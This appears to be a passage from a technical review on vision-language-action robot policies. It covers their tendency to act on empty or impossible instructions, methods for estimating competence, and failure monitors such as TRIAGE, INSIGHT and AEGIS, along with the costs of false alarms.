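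The table covers six trained policies from five model families. It shows how often each one did the instructed task, and how often it completed any of the ten tasks when the instruction was empty or just "do something".

| Policy | Instructed task | Empty instruction | "Do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned for the study) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
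| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |

None of the six policies ever held still. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but with an empty instruction it moved its gripper to the stove in 198 of 200 episodes. The other policies each favoured one or two tasks. With no instruction, π0.5 mostly put the bowl on the plate, and NVIDIA's version of GR00T mostly put the bowl on top of the cabinet.

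The two GR00T policies also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", and they moved in all 400 episodes. The fine-tuned version completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 61% of its episodes and NVIDIA's version in 73%, so a robot told to paint the cabinet red might turn on the stove instead. The instruction did affect which task the policies chose, because when it named a different but feasible task in the same kitchen, they did that task 92% and 96% of the time.

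Blocking all movement when there is no command helps little in a two-layer robot, because the reasoning agent keeps writing commands. For example, Lin and colleagues' upper model sent an order to add green onion when there was none on the table, and such a block would have let that order through.

The usual benchmark score counts only the task that the scene was set up for, so it does not show this behaviour. With an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T completed that task in only 6.5% of episodes, but it completed some task in 63%.

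These results all come from one simulated kitchen and from policies fine-tuned on this family of tasks. A policy with broader training might be less likely to put bowls on plates.

### Attempts to make the policy hold still

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. None of the six policies ever kept the arm still with this sentence added. Three completed more unrequested tasks with it than without it, and SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%.

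A gate worked much better. Before the arm moves, the policy generates one action chunk for the real instruction and another for an empty one, starting from the same random noise. If the two chunks are nearly the same, the instruction made no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. Jang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances between chunks generated for the same instruction with different noise. For the fine-tuned GR00T, this threshold was 1.179, which easily separated "do something" (median distance 0.227) from real instructions (2.670).

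The gate worked for five of the six policies, wrongly blocking at most 5% of real instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of them and let through 34% of the episodes with the instruction "xxx". Passing the gate shows only that the instruction changed the robot's movement. "Paint the cabinet red" could pass by sending the arm towards the cabinet, so the gate does not test whether the policy can carry out the instruction.

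The remaining method was to retrain GR00T. In 15% of the training samples, Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty, neutral or random one and set the correct action to staying still. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The retrained policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such instructions, and almost never touched anything. But their arms drifted slowly, and the share of episodes that counted as staying still ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the seed and the wording.

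Retraining did not help when the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen. The retrained policies never held still, and they completed one of the available tasks in 66–70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for GR00T without this training. They had learned to recognise text that is not an instruction, but a request for an absent object is worded like any other instruction.

Jang and colleagues cite two efforts by other researchers to train VLAs to reject bad instructions. *Do What?* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) teaches VLAs to reject impossible requests, and *RationalVLA* (Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a rejection path so that a separate decision comes before any movement. Jang and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Hou and colleagues, in which prompting VLAs to check an instruction's premise did not consistently change their behaviour.

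A policy trained to refuse impossible requests may learn to reject odd sentences instead, if every impossible request in its training data sounds odd. A fairer test would use the same sentence, such as "pick up the green cup", in two kitchens that differ only in whether the cup is there. Passing this test would solve only part of the problem, because the policy may still drop a cup that is there.

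### What competence depends on

Competence, the policy's chance of success, depends on three things:

$$c(\pi, g, s) = P(\text{success} \mid \pi, g, s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $g$ the subtask and $s$ the scene. Changing any one of them can change the answer. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the success rates of OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, on 40 simulated tasks with 50 attempts each. OpenVLA moved a bowl onto a plate 94% of the time when the bowl started next to a small dish, but only 50% of the time when it started on top of the dish. With the 80% threshold from the cup example, the reasoning agent should delegate the first task and hand over the second, although the object, destination and policy are the same.

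Low competence is easy to confuse with other problems that call for a different response.

| Situation | What is missing | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Cup with an awkward shape | Skill in this policy | Hand over |
| "Paint the cabinet red", with no paint in the house | Something no policy could supply | Decline |
| "Put the pan away if it has cooled", with cameras only | A temperature reading | Ask someone to check |
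| Cup in a colour absent from the training data | Possibly nothing | Delegate, if other evidence is good |

A missing sensor needs its own row, as the pan example shows. If the robot hands over to a person who steers the arm remotely, that person sees the pan through the same cameras and can't tell whether it is hot either, so someone has to go into the kitchen.

The coloured cup is merely new, and novelty alone is weak evidence of failure. Mahato and Ren (2026) write in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure. They tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks. It failed in 43 of 100 episodes even with normal camera images, and in 83 when they covered part of the image with a black rectangle.

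When Mahato and Ren changed the image's colours instead, they recorded no failures in 100 episodes. This novelty seems clearly harmless, though it is strange that the policy did so much better with distorted colours than with normal ones. All these runs used a single random seed, so the colour result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

To decide before the arm moves, the reasoning agent therefore needs an estimate of the low-level policy's competence. The "none of the above" option in Yuan and colleagues' system provides one, but it requires a world model to predict the outcomes. Other methods calculate a score from the policy itself.

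### Distance from the training data

In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) measure how far the robot's current view is from those in its training data. Their system chooses once, at the start of each task, whether to act, think or abstain. If it chooses *act*, the policy proceeds as usual. If it chooses *think*, the robot pauses while the vision-language part of the VLA describes the objects and works out subgoals, which the system adds to the instruction. If it chooses *abstain*, the robot leaves the task undone, which amounts to declining it, or handing it over if someone is there to take it.

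The version that worked best in their tests uses only the camera images:

1. SmolVLA's image encoder turns the images into long lists of numbers, and the system averages these into one list of 768.
2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces the list to 64 numbers, $z$.
3. A *Gaussian mixture model* describes the training views as three overlapping clusters. Cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a matrix $\Sigma_k$ that records how widely it spreads in each direction.
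4. The system calculates the distance from the current view to the nearest cluster.
5. A small neural network converts this distance into probabilities for act, think and abstain, and the system takes the most probable.

The distance in step 4 is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z - \mu_k)}$$

The distance measures how far a view is from the centre of the training views, relative to how much those views varied in that direction. Suppose the training views varied a lot in brightness, with a standard deviation of 5 units, and little in object shape, with a standard deviation of 1. A view 5 units brighter than the centre is then at a distance of 1, while a view whose objects differ from the centre by 5 units in shape is at a distance of 5.

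To train the small network, Izzo and colleagues used views from the policy's own benchmark, LIBERO, as examples of when to act. For abstaining, they used recordings of the same type of arm in other settings, with different cameras, lighting and objects. For cases in between, they blended the two kinds of view in random proportions and labelled the results "think". They could have used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the original tasks, but that would have suited only VLAs trained on LIBERO, and they wanted a method that other VLAs could use too. The blending formula favours extreme proportions, and about 41% of the blends are at least nine-tenths one kind of view. Many "think" examples must therefore look almost exactly like "act" or "abstain" examples, which may partly explain why every version of the system was worst at recognising this class.

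They compared several versions by macro-F1.

| What the small network receives | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster, images only | 84.3% |
| Distance to the single nearest training view, images only | 73.9% |
| Cluster distances for images, text and both together, plus the nearest view | 71.4% |
| Raw image and text features, no distances | 63.8% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster, text only | 54.8% |

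Images were a much better guide than text. The text-only version did not recognise a single "think" case, while the image-only cluster version never confused "act" with "abstain". Izzo and colleagues suggest that instructions stay much the same when the scene becomes harder, so the change doesn't show up in the text. A later revision of the paper, which labels its training data by whether the policy succeeded, puts combined image and text features slightly ahead of images alone. It is therefore uncertain whether adding text does harm, but the 30-point gap between images alone and text alone is far larger than the effect of adding text to images.

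The image-only version cannot distinguish between instructions given in the same scene, because its input does not include the words. In Jang and colleagues' kitchen, it would calculate the same distance for "open the drawer" and "paint the cabinet red", so it would let the policy act on both or neither.

Adding text doesn't automatically solve this. Izzo and colleagues encode the instruction with a text model that doesn't receive the image, then join the lists of image and text features end to end. "Pick up the milk" is an ordinary instruction and a table without milk is an ordinary view, so neither is far from the training data, even though the combination is wrong. A distance between the joined lists can reveal a bad combination only if the clusters record which instructions go with which scenes.

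The image-only system's result on LIBERO-PRO doesn't answer this objection, because the episodes don't test a new instruction in a familiar scene. The system abstained in 112 of 120 episodes in which the task had changed, compared with 17 of 120 on the original tasks. But it never receives the instruction, so it must have reacted to differences in how the scenes looked.

Abstaining early saved a lot of time. On one set of changed tasks, the plain policy spent an average of 156 seconds per episode and never succeeded, while the full system took less than 4 seconds. Izzo and colleagues also tried ten tasks on a small real arm. The robot completed all four familiar tasks and abstained from all three designed to be beyond its abilities. Of the three in between, it paused to think about two and completed them, but attempted the third without pausing and failed.

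### Disagreement between copies of the policy

If several copies of a policy trained on the same data propose different movements, the data probably didn't determine what to do. The earlier formula for epistemic uncertainty uses the same idea, but it requires the probability of each possible outcome. Calculating those probabilities takes too long for a policy trained by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action chunk in a few steps.

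Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, found a shortcut that they call *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD). At each step, the network $V$ gives a direction in which to change the half-finished chunk. VFD runs one copy from noise to a finished chunk and, at every step along the way, checks which direction the other copies would have taken from the same point. With $M$ copies and $N$ steps, the score is

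$$u = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{\tau_\ell}{1-\tau_\ell} \left\lVert V_i\big(A^{(i)}_{\tau_\ell}\big) - V_j\big(A^{(i)}_{\tau_\ell}\big) \right\rVert^2$$

$A^{(i)}_{\tau}$ is copy $i$'s partly finished chunk, $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random starting noise. With four steps, the weights $\tau/(1-\tau)$ are 0, 1/3, 1 and 3, so disagreement counts most when the chunk is nearly finished.

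These weights follow from a theorem in the paper. With infinitely many steps, the weighted sum for two copies equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between their distributions of movements, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Averaging this sum over all pairs gives an approximate upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty.

VFD gives little weight to differences between copies that are small compared with the variation in each copy's own movements. For example, if two copies choose gripper positions from bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $\Delta$ apart, the divergence is $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$. With centres 6 cm apart, the divergence is 18 if the standard deviation is 1 cm, but only 0.5 if it is 6 cm.

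This should avoid some of the needless interruptions that Yuan and colleagues saw with EnsembleDAgger when copies of a policy produced different but equally good grasps. Suppose every copy has learned to lift a mug by the handle or by the rim. Two runs may end in different grasps, but the copies should predict similar next movements when they continue from the same half-finished chunk.

Römer and colleagues tested VFD in simulation and on real robots. Its overall accuracy at detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods, and it predicted task performance more reliably. The method needs several trained copies, and at every step each copy must evaluate the others' half-finished chunks as well as its own. Rao (2026) criticises existing uncertainty methods for their extra training and computation, and instead looks for signs of uncertainty in the geometry of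 the velocity field.

### The Munich robot that stops when unsure

Römer and colleagues also use VFD to decide what a robot should learn next. Their method, SAVE, calculates the score for different tasks and starting positions, then requests human demonstrations where the score is highest. With a fixed number of demonstrations, SAVE raised the final average success rate on three real-world tasks from 39% to 47%.

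The Technical University of Munich presented this line of work in a November 2026 press release, idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026). The release describes a robot that stops when it cannot handle a situation and waits for help. A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the recording becomes training data. Ralf Römer, who led the research with Angela Schoellig, says that focusing on uncertain situations reduces the training required by up to 20%.

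Both also co-wrote the VFD paper, which has the same combination of failure detection and targeted training, so it is very probably the work behind the announcement. The paper's results are more modest than the headline. The robot succeeded only 47% of the time after targeted training, and the detector, although 8 points more accurate than its rivals, still misses some failures. The press release says that the robot can learn without putting people at risk, but neither figure measures that risk.

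The Munich robot can also learn new skills without losing old ones. For each new skill, Römer adds an *adapter*, a small extra network, and leaves the earlier ones in place. The system then picks the adapter that fits the task. *CLARE* (2026) describes a method of this kind. On real robots, measured forgetting stayed close to zero, and the system switched to the right adapters when the researchers changed the instruction partway through a task.

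Every new adapter changes the policy and may change which tasks it can do. An engineer may therefore have to set the stopping threshold again after the robot learns something new, as Yuan and colleagues did after retraining theirs.

### Entropy in the policy's output

OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 possible values, instead of using flow matching. It assigns a probability to every value, so the entropy of these probabilities, which can range from 0 to 8 bits for each number, is available without running the model again.

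Tang and colleagues found that the average entropy over a whole attempt is often useless for predicting failure. On a set of long tasks, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success) was 0.468, while guessing gives 0.5. Many failed attempts had low entropy except for a brief spike when something went wrong.

Tang and colleagues' own score averages the entropy over a sliding window of a few seconds and keeps the highest average. It also weights moments when the movement reverses direction differently, and gives each of the seven numbers its own weight. They fitted the weights and the window length to half of the recorded attempts and tested the score on the other half.

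| LIBERO task set | OpenVLA's success rate | AUROC, average entropy | AUROC, fitted score | Accuracy, fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 79.6% | 0.845 | 0.936 | 93.9% |
| Objects | 68.0% | 0.542 | 0.793 | 69.2% |
| Goals | 76.2% | 0.641 | 0.811 | 80.7% |
| Long tasks | 54.2% | 0.468 | 0.838 | 74.3% |

AUROC improved in every set. The accuracy results are less impressive because always predicting success would often be correct. On the object tasks, it would be correct about 68% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the fitted score. Routing decisions depend on a threshold, which can be badly placed even when the score ranks attempts well.

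The fitted weights also undermine Tang and colleagues' argument that shaky, reversing movements are a sign of trouble and should count more. On the object and goal tasks, the fitting procedure gave reversals a weight of 0.05 and smooth movement 0.95. The only consistent pattern is that uncertainty about the gripper always received the highest possible weight, which makes sense if most failures happen while grasping or releasing something.

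The best-performing windows are three to five seconds long, so the score is only available once the arm has been moving for that long. It can raise an alarm during a task, but it can't help the reasoning agent choose a route beforehand. The entropy of the first action would be available in time, but Tang and colleagues don't test it by itself.

### Competence or unfamiliarity

A score that measured only unfamiliarity would do well on most of these tests, because the unfamiliar cases are usually the ones in which the policy fails. In Izzo and colleagues' simulations, the plain policy succeeded in 90 of 120 episodes on the original tasks, but in only 2 of 240 when the benchmark had changed the objects' positions or the task. A detector of unusual images would seem to detect failures very well there.

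The informative cases are familiar tasks that the policy fails and unfamiliar tasks that it completes, and Izzo and colleagues report both. This table totals their results across the four sets of original tasks and across the same tasks with altered objects.

| | Original tasks | Altered objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, successes | 90 of 120 (75%) | 62 of 120 (52%) |
| Full system, abstentions | 17 | 49 |
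| Full system, successes among attempts | 95 of 103 (92%) | 65 of 71 (92%) |

On the original tasks, the system succeeded in 95 of its 103 attempts, compared with about 77 expected if it had abstained at random. Thinking first can explain at most 12 of the 18 extra successes, because the robot did so in only 12 of these episodes. With altered objects, a detector that flagged anything new would have abstained nearly every time and lost about half of the available successes. The system abstained in 49 episodes, and its total number of successes rose slightly. Its distances therefore do seem to carry some information about competence, which is surprising because the network learned when to abstain from images taken in other laboratories.

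Izzo and colleagues used the tasks the policy had failed on these benchmarks as the cases for abstaining, so the system may partly have been recognising particular tasks. They also count all 316 abstentions in simulation as prevented failures, though very likely at least one interrupted an attempt that would have worked. Checking this would require letting the plain policy continue from the same starting positions and counting its successes.

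Disagreement between copies comes closer to measuring a lack of knowledge, but copies can agree and all be wrong. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, each sentence about an absent object led to the same pattern of outcomes in all three retrained policies and in the GR00T comparison policy. The four policies shared a starting point and were trained on the same demonstrations, much as the copies in an ensemble would be. Disagreement between them might therefore have been low on the instructions that should have stopped the robot. Young's networks, which came to agree on 50% for the unfamiliar jar, show the same problem more simply. Disagreement also misses the wet plate, because every copy can correctly predict that it will slip half the time.

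The most direct approach is to train a detector on the policy's successes and failures. *SAFE*, a failure detector from 2025, does this with a VLA's internal features, which contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. But it needs recordings of failures, and Römer and colleagues point out that these can be costly and unsafe to collect on real robots.

The cost rule requires a probability of success, so a raw score, such as a distance of 7 or a disagreement of 18, has to be converted into one. The engineer can do this by counting outcomes. Suppose a policy has made 40 attempts at similar subtasks with scores in a certain range, and 26 succeeded. Its estimated competence is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 78%. The whole interval is below the 80% threshold from the cup example, so the robot should hand over. To check whether the score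 measures more than novelty, the engineer can repeat the count using only familiar scenes. If the success rate there is the same at every score, the score measures only novelty.

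## Pausing during a task when the view is poor or the movement is failing

A competence estimate made before the arm moves may be out of date a few seconds later. The robot's forearm may block the camera's view of the cup, the cup may slip in the gripper, or someone may put a cereal box in front of the cup. The reasoning agent then has to decide again, while the arm is moving, whether to delegate, pause, or hand the decision to a person.

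Small errors also compound. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and a mistake leaves it in an unfamiliar position from which it never recovers. On average, it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step task in that state, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) cites this pattern as typical of long robot tasks. It is a classical result about policies that imitate demonstrations.

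An alarm during a movement is only a score that has crossed a threshold. The robot still has to choose a response.

| Response | What it changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause to look | The view | A box hides the mug |
| Pause to replan | The next subtask | The mug has rolled under the table |
| Switch to another policy | The controller | The mug is in plain view, but the gripper keeps missing the handle |
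| Call for help | Who does the work | The other responses are unlikely to work |

Switching policies is still delegation, because a learned policy does the work and nobody is interrupted.

### TRIAGE: separate alarms for bad readings and unexpected movement

Kumar and colleagues built TRIAGE to respond differently to bad sensor readings and to movements that don't have their usual effect. They tested it on a simulated Franka arm that had to lift a cube. The policy received 36 numbers, including the joints' positions and speeds and the cube's position, but no camera images.

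The score for bad readings is their Mahalanobis distance from normal ones, and the alarm goes off above the 95th percentile of normal distances.

For the other score, five small networks learn to predict how each reading will change after a given action. The score is the typical error of their average prediction:

$$\sigma_{\text{dyn}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G}\left(\bar f_j - \Delta o_j\right)^2}$$

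Here $\bar f_j$ is the predicted change in reading $j$, $\Delta o_j$ is the actual change, and $G$ is the set of readings that the networks predict well in normal operation. If an action usually raises the cube by 2 cm but this time raises it by only 1 cm, the error for that reading is 1 cm. Sensor noise could also make these predictions less accurate, so Kumar and colleagues added noise to the networks' training inputs but not to the correct answers.

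Each alarm has its own correction. When the readings seem bad, TRIAGE takes five fresh readings of the same moment and averages them, which cuts the variance of random noise to a fifth. When the arm's movements don't have their usual effect, TRIAGE shrinks each action by 30%. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues built a version with one combined alarm, which applies both corrections whenever either score is too high. They ran each version for 1,000 episodes per condition.

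| Success rate | No disturbance | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always average the readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always shrink the movements | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined alarm | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate alarms | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Separate alarms did best under every disturbance, and the gap was widest, at 21 points, when both disturbances occurred together. The noise alarm then went off on 84.6% of steps, so the combined version shrank the arm's movements at least that often, compared with 13.8% of steps for the separate version. Needless shrinking probably explains much of the gap. When Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of shrinking from 15% to 50%, the combined version's success rate fell from 63.2% to 54.8%, while the separate version's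 stayed near 80%.

With the heavier cube, the combined alarm did worse than leaving the policy alone (70.1% against 72.4%). A gap that small could be chance in a single comparison, though the alarm did worse with all four changes to the cube's weight and friction. The results where the robot always applied one correction are stronger evidence. Averaging the readings when only the weight had changed lowered success by 7.6 points, and shrinking the movements when only the sensors were noisy lowered it by 5.4.

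The harm from averaging may occur only in the simulator. Averaging five exact readings would change nothing, so the correction must have added noise to accurate readings. A real sensor always has some noise, and the main drawback of averaging its readings would be the delay. The harm from shrinking movements seems more likely to occur on real robots too, because a weaker correction during a grasp can let the object slip.

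TRIAGE also relied on a simulator that generated fresh readings from the true state of the arm and cube, information a real robot lacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could use a filter or a learned denoiser instead. Their evidence that the two scores are nearly independent is a correlation of 0.048 from a separate experiment on videos of pedestrians.

### INSIGHT: learning when to call for help

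TRIAGE needs a known correction for each alarm. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small model to predict when a robot should ask a person for help. Their robot ran π0-FAST, a VLA that generates each action chunk as a sequence of tokens, like a language model. INSIGHT records four numbers for every token: the entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and two uncertainty estimates labelled aleatoric and epistemic.

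The last two come from the raw scores behind the probabilities, which contain information missing from the probabilities. For example, two tokens can each have a probability of 50% whether their raw scores are both 10 or both 1. INSIGHT's epistemic formula adds 1 to each score, then divides the number of tokens by the total. The result is 2/22 = 0.09 when both scores are 10 and 2/4 = 0.5 when both are 1.

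A transformer with about 300,000 parameters processes these numbers in order and outputs the probability that the robot needs help with the chunk. This lets it detect patterns that an average would hide, such as a short spike in uncertainty near the end. The sequence covers only one chunk, though, so this version can't account for how uncertainty changed earlier in the task.

Karli and colleagues compared two kinds of training label. For *strong* labels, an expert marked every step at which the robot's action did not contribute to the task. For *weak* labels, they recorded only whether the whole episode succeeded, and the model had to work out which steps mattered. Strong labels are slow to produce and partly subjective. Weak labels take little effort to produce, but every step of a successful episode then counts as one where the robot needed no help, even if it fumbled and recovered.

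The table compares each method's alarms with the expert's step labels. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of steps needing help that triggered an alarm. The "changed scenes" contained unfamiliar objects or objects that had been moved.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision, changed scenes | Recall, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, strong labels | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
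| INSIGHT, weak labels | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Threshold on entropy | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |

In familiar scenes, the model trained on strong labels was much more precise than a conformal threshold on entropy and caught nearly as many of the steps that needed help. In changed scenes, it missed more than half of those steps. This is a serious weakness because detecting when a robot needs help matters most in unfamiliar scenes.

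The labels also affected when the models raised alarms. In failed episodes, the strong-label model raised its first alarm at step 5.6 on average, and the weak-label model at step 7.9. Episodes lasted about 15 steps, judging by the reported alarm counts and rates. The strong-label model also interrupted successful episodes more often, an average of 0.71 times per episode compared with 0.12 for the weak-label model.

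Karli and colleagues measured whether alarms matched the labels, but not whether a person's help then saved the task. An alarm that matches its label can still come too late to prevent the failure, for example after the mug has hit the floor.

### AEGIS: bringing in a stronger policy

Chen did measure whether acting on the alarm kept the task from failing. In AEGIS, a 450-million-parameter policy called SmolVLA controls the arm by default. When an alarm goes off, control passes to π0.5, which has 4.14 billion parameters.

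The alarm comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. At each chunk, it takes 720 numbers from layer 15 of the part of SmolVLA that generates actions and estimates the probability that the episode will fail. Chen trained it only on the first 30% of each episode, so that it would learn early signs of failure. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes a similar monitor that uses little compute and predicts the arm's grasp target.

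Chen ran 700 episodes of simulated tabletop tasks, starting each system from the same arrangements. SmolVLA alone succeeded in 54. Two comparison systems used π0.5 about as much as AEGIS did, but without the probe. "Blind" switching matched how often AEGIS switched and how late in an episode it did so, while "random" switching matched only how often.

| System | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes disrupted, of 54 | Total successes, of 700 |
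|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 109 |
| Blind switching | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 67 |
| Random switching | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 77 |

AEGIS rescued about twice as many episodes as either control, so the probe helps to choose when to switch. The size of the advantage is less certain because the simulator gave different results on different computers. When Chen repeatedly chose among the available results at random, the typical advantage fell from about 5 percentage points to about 2.5.

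The results give weaker support for bringing in a stronger policy. Chen also tested a version that rolled back to an earlier point and let SmolVLA try again, and it rescued 15.5% of failures without using π0.5. Chen had planned to require that AEGIS beat this method with equal resources. If the rollback restores a saved simulator state, a real robot could not do the same, but it can often back away from an object and retry.

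Running π0.5 from start to finish rescued only 31.9% of failures and succeeded in 36% of all episodes. In an earlier trial in the same study, its success rate on these tasks was about 95%. A drop that large suggests something in the main run reduced the policies' performance, which makes the rescue rates hard to generalise.

### From AUROC to false alarms

Over 2,792 episodes, the AEGIS probe had an AUROC of 0.764 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.84). The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold and on how often the policy fails.

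For a rough estimate, assume that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an AUROC of 0.764 gives $d \approx 1.02$. If an engineer sets the threshold so that 10% of successful episodes raise an alarm, the probe catches about 40% of failures. To catch 80% of failures, the engineer would have to accept alarms in 43% of successful episodes.

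Suppose a household robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would complete 900 of them. As in the cup example, a failure takes 50 minutes of someone's time and a handover takes 10. Assume that the robot hands over at every alarm and that the task then always succeeds.

| Threshold | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
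| Alarms in 10% of successes | 90 | 40 | 60 | 4,300 |
| Catches 80% of failures | 387 | 80 | 20 | 5,670 |

With the 10% threshold, more than two thirds of the alarms are false, but the monitor saves time overall because failures waste so much of it. With the more sensitive threshold, people would lose more time than they would without a monitor.

For a policy as weak as SmolVLA was in Chen's test, almost every alarm would be justified, because almost every episode fails. The harm from switching also depends on how often the policy succeeds by itself. AEGIS rescued 10.1% of the episodes that SmolVLA would have failed and disrupted 18.5% of those it would have completed. If both rates stayed the same, AEGIS would lower the success rate of any policy that succeeds more than about 35% of the time by itself, and a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would lose about 16 points. These figures are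 rough because the disruption rate comes from only ten episodes, but Chen cites a similar result for language-model agents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev et al., 2026) found that acting on a predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower task success by 26 points.

A monitor that checks the robot repeatedly also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 10% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, 65% of successful episodes raise at least one false alarm within 10 checks, and 88% within 20. Successive checks are not independent, so the real figures should be lower, but they can still be high. KAIKAKU's *AEGIS*, a demonstration page from Chen's company, replays the probe on 112 recorded episodes at one fixed threshold. In the first 30% of each episode, the probe flagged 62 of the 84 failures and none of the 28 successes. Later in the episodes, it also flagged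 22 of the 28 successes. These figures may overstate the probe's accuracy, because KAIKAKU calibrated the threshold on the same episodes.

Mahato and Ren found the same problem with a probe on OpenVLA. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 but still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the camera images were normal. Their AUROC measures only how well the probe separates the steps just before a failure from earlier steps in failed episodes, and they tested the probe on the same starting arrangements they had trained it on. They also set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 15 steps in a normal 300-step episode exceed it.

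### A mug behind a cereal box

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug, but a cereal box hides all of the mug except the rim. A distance score based on the camera image may rise immediately if half-hidden mugs were rare in the training data. The entropy of the action tokens may rise as the gripper approaches, because the mug could be in several positions that fit the camera image. TRIAGE's prediction error would probably stay low until the gripper touched something. In the cube experiment, the prediction-error alarm went off mainly while the arm was grasping or holding.

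A trained probe's performance is harder to predict on a kind of image problem it wasn't trained on, such as a cereal box blocking the view. Mahato and Ren trained their probe on images with a black rectangle over part of the scene, and its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when they shifted the image sideways instead.

None of these scores identifies the box as the problem, so the reasoning agent has to work that out from the image. It should then move the camera. Averaging several readings, as TRIAGE does, would not help, because that removes random noise and the box would appear in every photograph taken from the same position.

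The second view also helps to diagnose the problem, especially if the monitor calculates its score again.

| Second view | Score afterwards | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Mug fully visible | Low | Delegate |
| Mug fully visible | Still high | Switch policy or hand over |
| No mug behind the box | Either | Replan, or ask where it is |
| Mug still hidden | Either | Look from another angle or hand over |

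If the score stays high even when the mug is in full view, the policy may be unable to grasp this mug, and more looking won't change that.

A robot that keeps finding a hidden mug needs a rule for when to stop looking. With the times from the cup example, one more look is worth its minute only if it has more than about a 13% chance of working. That chance falls with every failed attempt, because each failure is evidence that no available angle will help. Suppose there is initially a 70% chance that some angle reveals the mug, and that when one does, each look has a 60% chance of finding it. The first look then works with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. After one failure, the chance that any angle will help drops to

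$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3} = 48\%$$

so the second look has a 29% chance of working. The third has 16% and the fourth only 8%. The robot should therefore look up to three times and then hand over. Its expected loss is about 7 minutes, compared with 10 for handing over immediately. If the arm is already holding a full bowl, moving the camera could cause a spill, and it may be better to hand over sooner.

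### Stopping without freezing

An early alarm leaves more time to respond, but a very early one can be hard to tell from a false alarm. Mahato and Ren trained their probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. In one test with images partly covered by a black rectangle, its warnings came an average of 182 steps before the recorded failure. The movement might already have been going wrong by then, or the probe might have been reacting to the rectangle.

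They also tried three automatic responses to a warning: sending a dummy action, repeating the last action, and ending the episode. Each warning lasted three steps, followed by a five-step break. With partly covered images, the robot that sent dummy actions received an average of 10 warnings per episode. The camera image barely changes while the arm stands still, so the warning may well return. Repeating the last action could be worse. If each action is a small movement from the current position, the arm keeps moving in the direction that caused the warning.

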